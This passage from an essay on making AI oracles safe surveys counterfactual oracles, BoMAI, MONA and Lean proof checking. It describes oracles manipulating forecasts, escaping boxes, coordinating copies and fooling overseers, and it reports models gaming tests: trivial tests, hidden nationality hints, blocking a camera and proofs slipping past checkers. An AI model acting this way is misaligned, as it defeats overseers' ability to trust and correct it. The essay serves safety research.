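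No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, and no existing neural network could simulate a universe long enough for life to evolve in it, so the argument is not a forecast about today's models. But if the scheming programs outweigh the others in the prior, the argument refutes the general claim that a predictor is safe whenever it has no goals and predicts as well as its data allow.

### Agents inside a prediction

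The problem also arises in a less exotic way, when people ask a predictor what an agent would write. Suppose the town asks for the flood-control program that an expert will publish in 2040. If the predictor expects AI systems to write 90% of such programs by then, and 5% of those systems to be hostile, a sample from its predictions has a 4.5% chance of being a hostile system's program. In that case, the town runs a program that serves the hostile system's goal, even though the predictor has no goal and its prediction may be perfectly accurate.

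*Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses this danger for language models. It suggests asking about situations in which a dangerous AI is unlikely to be the author, for example because events have delayed the development of advanced AI. This helps most with modest requests. The further a request goes beyond what people could write, the higher the probability an accurate predictor will assign to an AI having written the result.

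Users could also create an agent by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly queries Scientist AI about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, then carries out the answer. This program, much like the "master" program that worried Tallinn, would make a predictor without goals part of a system with a goal.

### How Scientist AI's designers answer

Bengio and colleagues give two replies to Christiano's argument. The first is that hidden goals make a theory longer, which lowers its prior probability. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would reduce that probability by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate plan would need many more than ten. The second is that when a network has limited computing power, using any of it to plan a world takeover would make its predictions less accurate somewhere else.

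The reply about length does not seem to address Christiano's main point. It assumes that someone has to add the agent to an honest theory, but his agents evolve from simple laws and may need no extra bits. The reply about computing power is stronger, because simulating a universe to predict a river takes an enormous amount of computation. It is less effective against a small inner optimiser whose planning also improves its predictions. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

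In the group's later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem of simulated agents by relabelling the training data. Most text enters the training set as a record that somebody made a claim, and the system treats the truth of the claim as a separate hypothesis. For example, it learns that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, without taking the claim as true. A town could then ask how likely its dam is to be safe and get that probability, rather than a prediction of what an engineer or a hostile AI would write about the dam.

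This works only if the system takes "the dam is safe" to mean what the town means by it. The system might instead learn it as "a well-informed person would say that the dam is safe". Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn the intended meaning, because one fact can explain many people's statements, but they treat this as an assumption that needs testing. They also haven't yet produced a complete algorithm for relabelling the data.

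Their other main requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, which never favours a predictor for the effects of its predictions. Developers must not choose between two versions of the river oracle by releasing both and keeping the one whose forecasts come true more often, since that could favour a version that makes its own forecasts come true. They may add the later river levels to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

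They illustrate the formal version of this requirement with a number z that moves up or down by 1 at each step, where the published forecast influences the direction. The laws are the same if up and down are swapped, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat mirror images alike. If b(z) is how far its forecast of an upward step exceeds 1/2, then

b(−z) = −b(z).

To bring the number to 10, a predictor would have to push it up at both 5 and −5, which the equation forbids. But it could still steer the number to 0 by pushing it down from 5 and up from −5. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has. It also applies fully only to an ideal predictor, because a partly trained one can make asymmetric mistakes.

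As a further safeguard, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. Raising the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, for example, raises the log-odds by about 0.70. Because the guardrail depends on the same predictor, an inner optimiser could give a misleading answer and also understate the risk of releasing it.

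Bengio and colleagues address this with a theorem. They call a predictor dangerous if it would raise the risk of the specified harm above a chosen limit even behind the guardrail, and they group predictors by how large their training error is. The theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

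Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But an inner optimiser would produce all 10,000 mistakes from a single cause. If one predictor in a billion contained one, R would be about 10⁻⁹, however many mistakes the harm required.

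C is harder to judge. A network with random settings almost never plans a rhyme or a route through a Sokoban level, but training produces networks that do, so training can enormously increase the share of planners. The safety argument holds only if the share of planners with dangerous goals doesn't grow in the same way. Consequence-invariant training never rewards such goals directly, which is a reason to expect that it won't. But these goals could still become common if they happened to accompany something that improves predictions.

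Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice, so they suggest looking for dangerous predictors among those with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none. The paper leaves experiments to future work. Its argument excludes harm from honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, and covers only harms that need many wrong safety judgements or very large errors. It may not cover a single modest mistake about when to open a dam.

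The predictor is only one component of a useful system. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a separate agent proposes installing a software patch, and Scientist AI forecasts the consequences while other controls check the result. Bengio and colleagues also allow surrounding software to search databases, run simulations and call other programs on the predictor's behalf, under explicit rules that people can audit. If a component learns which tools to use, they want its success measured only by improvement in the predictor's training objective, not by any effect on the world. But that component would still choose methods by how much they improve the answer, so the designers would have to decide which tools it may use.

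## Can the oracle be given no reason to influence the world?

Designers who can't be sure that their oracle has no goals could instead change how they score it, so that the river oracle, for example, would gain nothing by opening the dam.

Most of this research starts with the influence an oracle has through its answers, since even an oracle in a perfect box has that.

### A forecast that ruins a bank

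Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle how likely a local bank is to fail this month, and prints the reply. The bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast. A forecast of 5% alarms nobody, so the chance stays at 5%. But a forecast of 99% makes customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the chance rises to 99%.

Both forecasts are correct once published, and the 99% forecast is a self-fulfilling answer. Under the squared penalty, the expected loss p(1 − p) is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. The oracle can therefore ruin the bank just by publishing the higher number, and its expected loss is about a fifth as large if it does.

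The best forecast for the oracle may not even be accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* has its own example of a bank run, in which a forecast p leads to a true probability of

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% exactly match the true probabilities that result from them, with expected squared penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But an oracle can reduce its expected penalty to 0.054 by forecasting a run with certainty, which makes the true probability 94.6%. The exaggeration lowers the penalty because it makes the outcome more predictable.

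For a yes-or-no question with the squared penalty, the best forecast between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − ½),

where f′(p) is how fast the true probability rises with the forecast. If f′(p) is 0.2 and the oracle says 90%, the truth is 82%. The paper proves limits on such errors for scoring rules in general, and errors above 5–10% were common in its simulations. It also shows how to choose a rule that makes the error on yes-or-no questions as small as the designers like, provided the forecast has only a limited influence. No rule can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

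A more accurate oracle would not save the bank, because its 99% forecast is already accurate. The designers need the oracle to gain nothing from the customers' reaction.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to the usual model of forecasting and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation. Chan's example of an audit is obtaining a financial institution's documents to see whether it misreported a figure. Finding out what a superintelligent oracle had privately concluded would be much harder.

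### Making forecasters compete

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. The forecast for an action then doesn't depend on whether people choose it, but the oracle can still influence their choice. Suppose a town has two plans, one with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance, and the oracle's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If its forecasts are honest, the town picks the better plan and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it instead gives the better plan only a 20% chance, the town picks the other one, whose result is easier to predict, and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56.

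Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the option that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* avoids this limit by using two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the others' average, so a more predictable outcome helps them all equally and raises no one's score. If one forecaster claims 20% for the better plan while the other honestly says 50%, the town acts on the more favourable forecast and the dishonest forecaster ends up 0.22 points behind. In toy-environment experiments, training on such scores prevented manipulation and could also remove it from models that had already learned it.

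The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. A river oracle that had secretly opened the dam would know something its rival didn't, so it would forecast the flood with near certainty and win easily. Competition could therefore increase the reward for secretly influencing the world, even though it removes the reward for influencing people through forecasts.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

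Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which can earn points only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. The oracle gives an answer o about some quantity F, such as whether the bank fails.
2. A random event E, called an erasure, occasionally hides the answer from everyone.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 and only then read the answer.
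4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against it.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where S is the scoring rule and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle's best answer is the expected value of F *given that nobody reads the answer*. For the bank, the expected penalties are:

| Forecast | If people read it | If nobody reads it |
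|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.9311 |

An ordinary oracle reports 99%, the forecast with the lower penalty in the middle column. Only the last column matters to a counterfactual oracle, so it reports 5%. If erasures happen 1% of the time, the newspaper can print that forecast the other 99% of the time.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws this design as two copies of the world. An arrow runs from the answer to the actual world, where people read it. The reward depends on the other copy, where nobody reads the answer, so no chain of arrows leads from the answer through its readers to the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the operators never have to erase an answer, because the oracle works out its answer in a model of the world that contains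 the erasures.

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested their design on 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company's profit was a fixed number b between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the profit was 0.7b plus 0.6 times the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on cases where the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, and its error in those cases fell to zero. It still made errors when people saw the forecast, because a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 once investors had read a forecast of 6. A self-fulfilling forecast for that company would have been 10.5.

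A counterfactual oracle therefore accurately predicts what would happen if it gave no answer. This is useful for warnings, because a town that learns how bad a flood would be if nobody prepared can then prepare. It is less useful for choosing a route to work, because drivers who read the forecast will fill the road that would have been clear.

The design also has practical drawbacks. If the oracle were asked one question a week and 1% of its answers were erased, only about one answer every two years would be scored. The scorer must also be able to find the correct answer after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer.

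After an erasure, the operators must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could foresee this and predict what will happen once people have read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the problem with the bank. In the comments under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post about the work, a reader suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will be erased too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a very unlikely world full of frustrated people. If 1% of answers are erased, three erasures in a row have a one-in-a-million chance. Armstrong preferred making erasures rarer to letting people ask again.

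### What the oracle does besides answering

Armstrong and O'Rorke assume that the box is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answer. They also assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer. Under these assumptions, an erasure removes all the oracle's influence on F. If the box is imperfect, an erasure still stops the answer from affecting F, but F can depend on everything else the oracle did.

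With erasures 1% of the time, the river oracle's expected reward is 0.0080 for using its own model, 0.0093 for borrowing computers and 0.00999 for opening the dam. These are the original scores divided by 100, so opening the dam is still the best policy. Similarly, the bank oracle could launch a subagent that spreads rumours about the bank while the oracle calculates, and then forecast failure. If an erasure follows, the bank will have failed and the forecast will be scored as correct.

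The oracle has to act before it knows whether its answer will be erased, so it would ruin the bank every time to earn a reward it receives 1% of the time. An oracle that could reach outside its box might also tamper with the erasures. The river oracle earns points only after an erasure, so it would gain by having every answer erased.

The counterfactual design therefore removes the oracle's reason to manipulate people through its answer, which no box could do, but it relies on the box to stop every other method of influence.

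### Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, allows people to read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list L of answers that the designers believe can't help it escape. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". If the question is which company's shares will do best next week, the list contains the companies, and the reward could be

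R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best company earns 1 point and the worst earns 0.

This oracle can answer some questions that are otherwise hard to score. Suppose a foundation wants to know which research project to fund. It can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The foundation's judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

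But a short list does not prevent self-fulfilling answers. Suppose the bank oracle may say only "it will fail" or "it will survive", and the customers react as before. "It will fail" is then correct 99% of the time and "it will survive" 95% of the time, so the oracle chooses the first answer and ruins the bank. Armstrong and O'Rorke accept this limit, and recommend asking only questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The operators have to judge which questions qualify, though they know less than the oracle about how people will react.

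Several short answers can also add up to a long one. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. If nobody can check either half separately, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend scoring the first oracle's half and terminating that oracle before running the next. This works only for questions whose parts somebody can check separately.

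### Resetting the oracle after each answer

Shutting down an oracle after each answer and restarting it from the same stored copy prevents it from remembering an unfinished plan. However, restarting it does not undo what it has already done. A program it saved on another machine, or a message it sent to an engineer, would still be there.

The oracle's reward also has to be *episodic*, meaning it depends on the current question alone. Otherwise, the oracle has a reason to help its later copies, and clearing its memory makes that harder but doesn't remove the reason. One reader of *Oracle paper* imagined a counterfactual oracle that answers every question with a message designed to get it released. Somebody would eventually read the message. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anybody reads it, so an oracle with an episodic reward gains nothing from being released.

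The reader asked whether this was "just assuming that the AI will play nice". Armstrong answered that the designers set the oracle's reward, so in theory they can make it episodic. This is a good answer for a system that pursues the reward its designers wrote, but a weaker one for a trained system, which may contain an inner optimiser with a different goal.

Another reader pointed out that even an episodic oracle might treat its own choice as evidence about other oracles. If it writes a message meant to free all oracles, it may conclude that earlier oracles, which reason the same way, probably did so too, and that one of them might be about to free it before the shutdown. Resetting the oracle doesn't prevent this, and might strengthen the inference by making the copies more alike. But the argument applies only to a system that considers what its actions are evidence of, as well as their effects,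 when choosing what to do.

### An agent whose rewards stop when the door opens

The counterfactual oracle is scored on outside events that happen after it answers, which gives a subagent time to influence them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that avoids this delay, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

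BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only its expected reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all its rewards for that episode. It could persuade the operator to launch a subagent afterwards, but the subagent would act too late to increase that reward. Unlike an oracle that the designers reset, BoMAI keeps its memory and learns from every past episode.

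Cohen and colleagues noticed a flaw in this reasoning. The rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and somebody could change them later. If BoMAI believed its true reward was whatever number the memory ends up holding, it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that eventually alters the memory.

Their remedy is to make BoMAI favour world models that need little working memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory has a starting weight proportional to

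β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

A model has to keep track of the room to predict what the operator will type. A model that predicts that outside events will alter the reward also has to keep track of the outside world, which should take more cells. If β is 1/2 and the second model needs 20 extra cells, it starts with about a millionth of the first model's weight.

The main safety theorem concerns "benign" world models. In a benign model, the reward for an episode does not depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused. The theorem is

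lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's most probable model is always benign) = 1.

The proof's three main assumptions are that the true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues support the last assumption with data on game-playing programs, which used more memory in larger environments. These data are only loosely related to the comparison the theorem needs.

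The theorem also doesn't limit how many episodes BoMAI needs before its model becomes benign. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.

BoMAI would also be a different kind of oracle. An operator in a sealed room can't check tomorrow's river level, so BoMAI's reward for a forecast depends on how convincing the operator finds it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that it will be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They don't consider this dangerous, and suggest that later operators could ask BoMAI for the best arguments against its earlier proposals. This seems reasonable for a proof or a research plan, but a town could still suffer a disaster if it acts on a flood forecast that is convincing but wrong.

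According to *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, any power BoMAI would seek "is bounded in scope to within the box". The operator is also in the box, so BoMAI could still gain by flattering or threatening them.

### Leaving the river out of the calculation

A river forecast has to be scored against what the river actually does. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) suggests a way to do this without rewarding the oracle for changing the river. In the paper, a part of the world is "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for.

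In Farquhar and colleagues' diagram, arrows lead from the agent's action A to the delicate part Z and to the rest of the world S, and from both of these to the reward R. The agent has an incentive to control Z only if a chain of arrows runs from A through Z to R. Farquhar and colleagues break that chain by calculating the reward from the value Z would have had if the agent had taken some default action, instead of from its actual value. The agent can still change Z in reality, but it gets no reward for doing so.

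Their simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. When the person's position is the delicate part, the agent calculates as if the person were still on the path, even after a push. Pushing therefore gains it nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it adapts to changes without having a reason to cause them.

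For the river oracle, Z would be the river level. If the oracle opened the dam and answered "yes", the scorer would compare that answer with the level the river would have reached with the dam closed. If that level had a 30% chance of exceeding three metres, opening the dam and saying "yes" would score 0.30, compared with 0.80 for the honest forecast. The score would be the same if a subagent opened the dam, so this scoring covers a method that the counterfactual oracle leaves open.

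But once somebody has opened the dam, nobody can measure what the river would have done if it had stayed closed. Farquhar and colleagues say that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify such effects without further assumptions. They suggest simulating the default behaviour, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or keeping Z at its starting value. The town could use a flood model for the simulation, but it would have little need for the oracle if that model were already excellent.

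The designers also have to decide which parts of the world are delicate. If they list only the river, borrowing computers still earns 0.93, because it improves the answer without affecting the river. Such a list can be incomplete, but it may be much shorter than a list of forbidden methods, since "the river" covers dams, barges and anything else that changes the water level.

Removing an incentive doesn't prevent accidents either. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever it shows them. An ordinary system gradually encourages more predictable tastes. When the method treated users' tastes as delicate, those tastes changed more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But the tastes still changed, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is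 safe only for things that are unlikely to be harmed by accident, which might include a dam with a locked control panel but probably not a frightened bank customer.

### Rewarding each step by approval

Farquhar later led a Google DeepMind team that tried to remove the reward for long plans in the training of language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, the action at step i gets credit only for

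r(i) = r_I(i) + r_A(i),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still carry out long tasks, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose the river oracle opens the dam at step 1 and gives a correct answer at step 5. Ordinary training rewards opening the dam because the later answer was correct. MONA rewards it only if the overseer thinks opening the dam was a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of diagram as before to prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control the current state and reward, but no incentive to control later states or rewards.

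They compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for variety. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. This model earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

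In another setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's finances predicted the "right" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored more because it had learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

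The third setting was a grid where an agent pushes a box into a hole while a camera watches. The episode is supposed to end after one box, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives final figures from the data the DeepMind team released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

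These results depend on how the overseer judges each step. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried judging summaries by their results, giving each one to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy's loan decision was correct. The model soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would use nationality, and the cheating returned. An overseer of the river oracle would make the same mistake by approving whichever steps had led to correct forecasts in trials.

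Heath replaced the perfect overseer with ones that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. The runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have needed more training. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because cheating required pushing two boxes into a hole, and an agent that can hardly push in one is unlikely to manage that.

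Even when MONA works, it discourages excellent plans that the overseer wouldn't understand, as well as harmful ones. One example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts until after the game. People would want a superintelligent oracle partly for ideas like that. Farquhar and colleagues, who give this example, don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think monitoring is enough. They present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

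It also does not protect against harm that takes only one step. The model in the programming test could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected result. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough that it cannot do unacceptable damage and the overseer can evaluate it accurately. This is difficult for the river oracle, because opening the dam may take one short command, which the oracle could send inside what looks like a request for yesterday's water levels.

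## Can the oracle be confined to methods that can be checked?

Under MONA, an overseer decides whether each step was a good idea, and a clever step can fool an overseer. Designers could instead use a checker, a separate, simpler program that tests an answer or a reasoning step against fixed rules. A checker might establish three different things:

- that the answer is right
- that each step the oracle states is valid
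- that the process behind the answer and the steps did nothing else.

Suppose somebody asks the oracle for the factors of 8,633 and it replies "89 × 97". Multiplying the two numbers confirms the answer, and if the oracle also prints a page of trial divisions, a program can check each line. Neither check would show whether the oracle had taken over a water utility's computers to do the division.

### An oracle that reports only whether a proof exists

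Arbital's set-theory oracle depends on checking the answer. People submit a mathematical statement, and a sealed machine searches for a proof. It passes any proof it finds to a checker, which turns on a lamp if every step follows from the axioms. In the strictest version, nobody sees the proof, so the oracle can't use it to persuade anyone.

If the checker works, a lit lamp means that the statement has a proof, whatever the oracle's goals are, so the oracle can't vouch for a falsehood. An unlit lamp is much less informative, because the statement may be false, unprovable or too hard for the oracle to prove, or the oracle may have withheld the proof. Withholding proofs gives the oracle a little influence. Given twenty provable statements, it could choose which lamps to light, and so pick one of about a million patterns.

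Arbital suggests that people might be able to build such a system safely, but sees no way to use it to save the world.

### How Lean checks a proof

The best-known checker of this kind is the kernel of Lean, a program for writing mathematics as code. In Lean, every statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel works out the type of a proposed proof and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) says the kernel is deliberately small so that people can audit it.

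Besides the rules built into its logic, Lean has three standard axioms, which *AXLE* (2026), a paper on tools for checking Lean proofs, names as the only ones a strict check should allow:

- *propext*: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- *Quot.sound*: mathematicians may treat equivalent objects as one object, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4.
- *Classical.choice*: a proof may pick an object from any collection that has at least one.

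Lean's logic differs slightly from the set theory in Arbital's example. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that mathematicians can translate set theory into this kind of logic, but translating back requires extra axioms about extremely large infinite sets. The difference would matter to few people asking an oracle for proofs.

In November 2026, AI systems used Lean to answer a question that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, both have n! terms when written out in full, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ when n is 20. The determinant has shortcuts that avoid nearly all of this work. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut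 using additions and multiplications.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof, which shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0.

The polynomial n^k equals 2^(k · log n), with logarithms to base 2. However large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k · log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs came with Lean versions, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that these certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

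Tallinn's test for a supposedly safe oracle was to ask it whether P equals NP, and VP ≠ VNP is the algebraic counterpart of that problem. People can check the answer in Lean without trusting the models. But the Lean file would look the same if the models had borrowed a million computers to write it, so it can't show that the search had no side effects, which was Tallinn's concern.

### Passing the checker without proving the intended statement

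The kernel checks only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. Somebody still has to check that this is the statement people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false.

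That mistake is fairly harmless, because no valid proof of a false statement exists. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives the example of "3/2 = 1.5". If an AI leaves out what kind of number it means, Lean may use whole-number division, and the AI proves that 3/2 = 1 instead. A flood engineer could have the same trouble when a town asks for a proof that its dam never releases more water than the channel can hold. If the code gives the flow in cubic metres but the capacity in litres, the limit is a thousand times too high, and Lean would accept the proof even if the dam could release more than the channel can hold.

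Such mistakes are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched about 10,000 problems from five widely used Lean problem sets and their variants, and found 398 defects that a computer could confirm. Some problems had conditions that nothing could satisfy, which makes a theorem vacuously true. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a research swarm from 2026 in which a shortcut in a definition allowed 34 of 71 Lean tasks to pass.

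A file can also be correct but cover less than readers assume. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Xena found about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Lean code still seems to count in a paper's favor, since OpenAI has retracted three papers from that release because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

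Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that comparing a statement with its intended meaning takes much less work than checking the proof, because statements are usually far shorter. The comparison can still take a lot of work. One AI-written proof of a theorem classifying the basic building blocks of finite symmetry draws on more than 250,000 lines of Lean. About 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that somebody has to read to know what the theorem means. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

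Another AI system could review the statements, but *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of machine learning, describes three wrong statements that survived several rounds of an AI's review of its own work. A person found the errors by constructing counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. For an answer-maximising system, it is probably safest for people to write the statements too, because a system that writes its own can choose ones that are easy to prove.

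### From a missing proof to a faulty kernel

Lean lets authors mark a gap in an unfinished proof with the word "sorry", which tells it to assume the missing part. People who test AI provers therefore scan proofs for that word. But in older versions of Lean, a bug in a search command could leave the same assumption in a proof without the usual warning. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, audited proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean. These proofs had compiled and passed the scan, but some depended on the hidden assumption:

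| Attempts per problem | Proofs rejected, ordinary sampling | Proofs rejected, tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

The largest figure is 19 of 44 accepted proofs, or 43%. More attempts produced more false proofs under both methods. This is expected when a system selects for whatever passes, though Bodla and Yang don't attribute the counts to the search method.

Scanning for "sorry" bans a specific term, and the model's proofs got past the ban with a close substitute. The fix was to list every axiom a proof depends on and reject the proof if any of them is outside a permitted set. Bostrom sketched a list of permissions in 2005, but this one works much better because axioms are exactly defined, unlike "shuffling electrons". The axiom check doesn't catch a shortcut in a definition, which changes the statement without changing which axioms the proof uses. *LongCat-Flash-Prover*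 (2026) therefore also checks that a model has not changed the theorem it was supposed to prove.

The kernel can be wrong too. The Collatz conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the conjecture, written with AI assistance. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Developers had already fixed nanoda's bug, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

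*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) concluded that independent checkers add little. Paulson knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and he suggested that they would fail along with it. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more bugs in the kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker therefore seems worth having. But a prover that searches for anything both checkers accept needs only one flaw in each, and the two flaws can be different.

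*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, one of four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, so confidence in con-leche depends partly on the official kernel. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, protects against faults in the compiler con-leche relies on.

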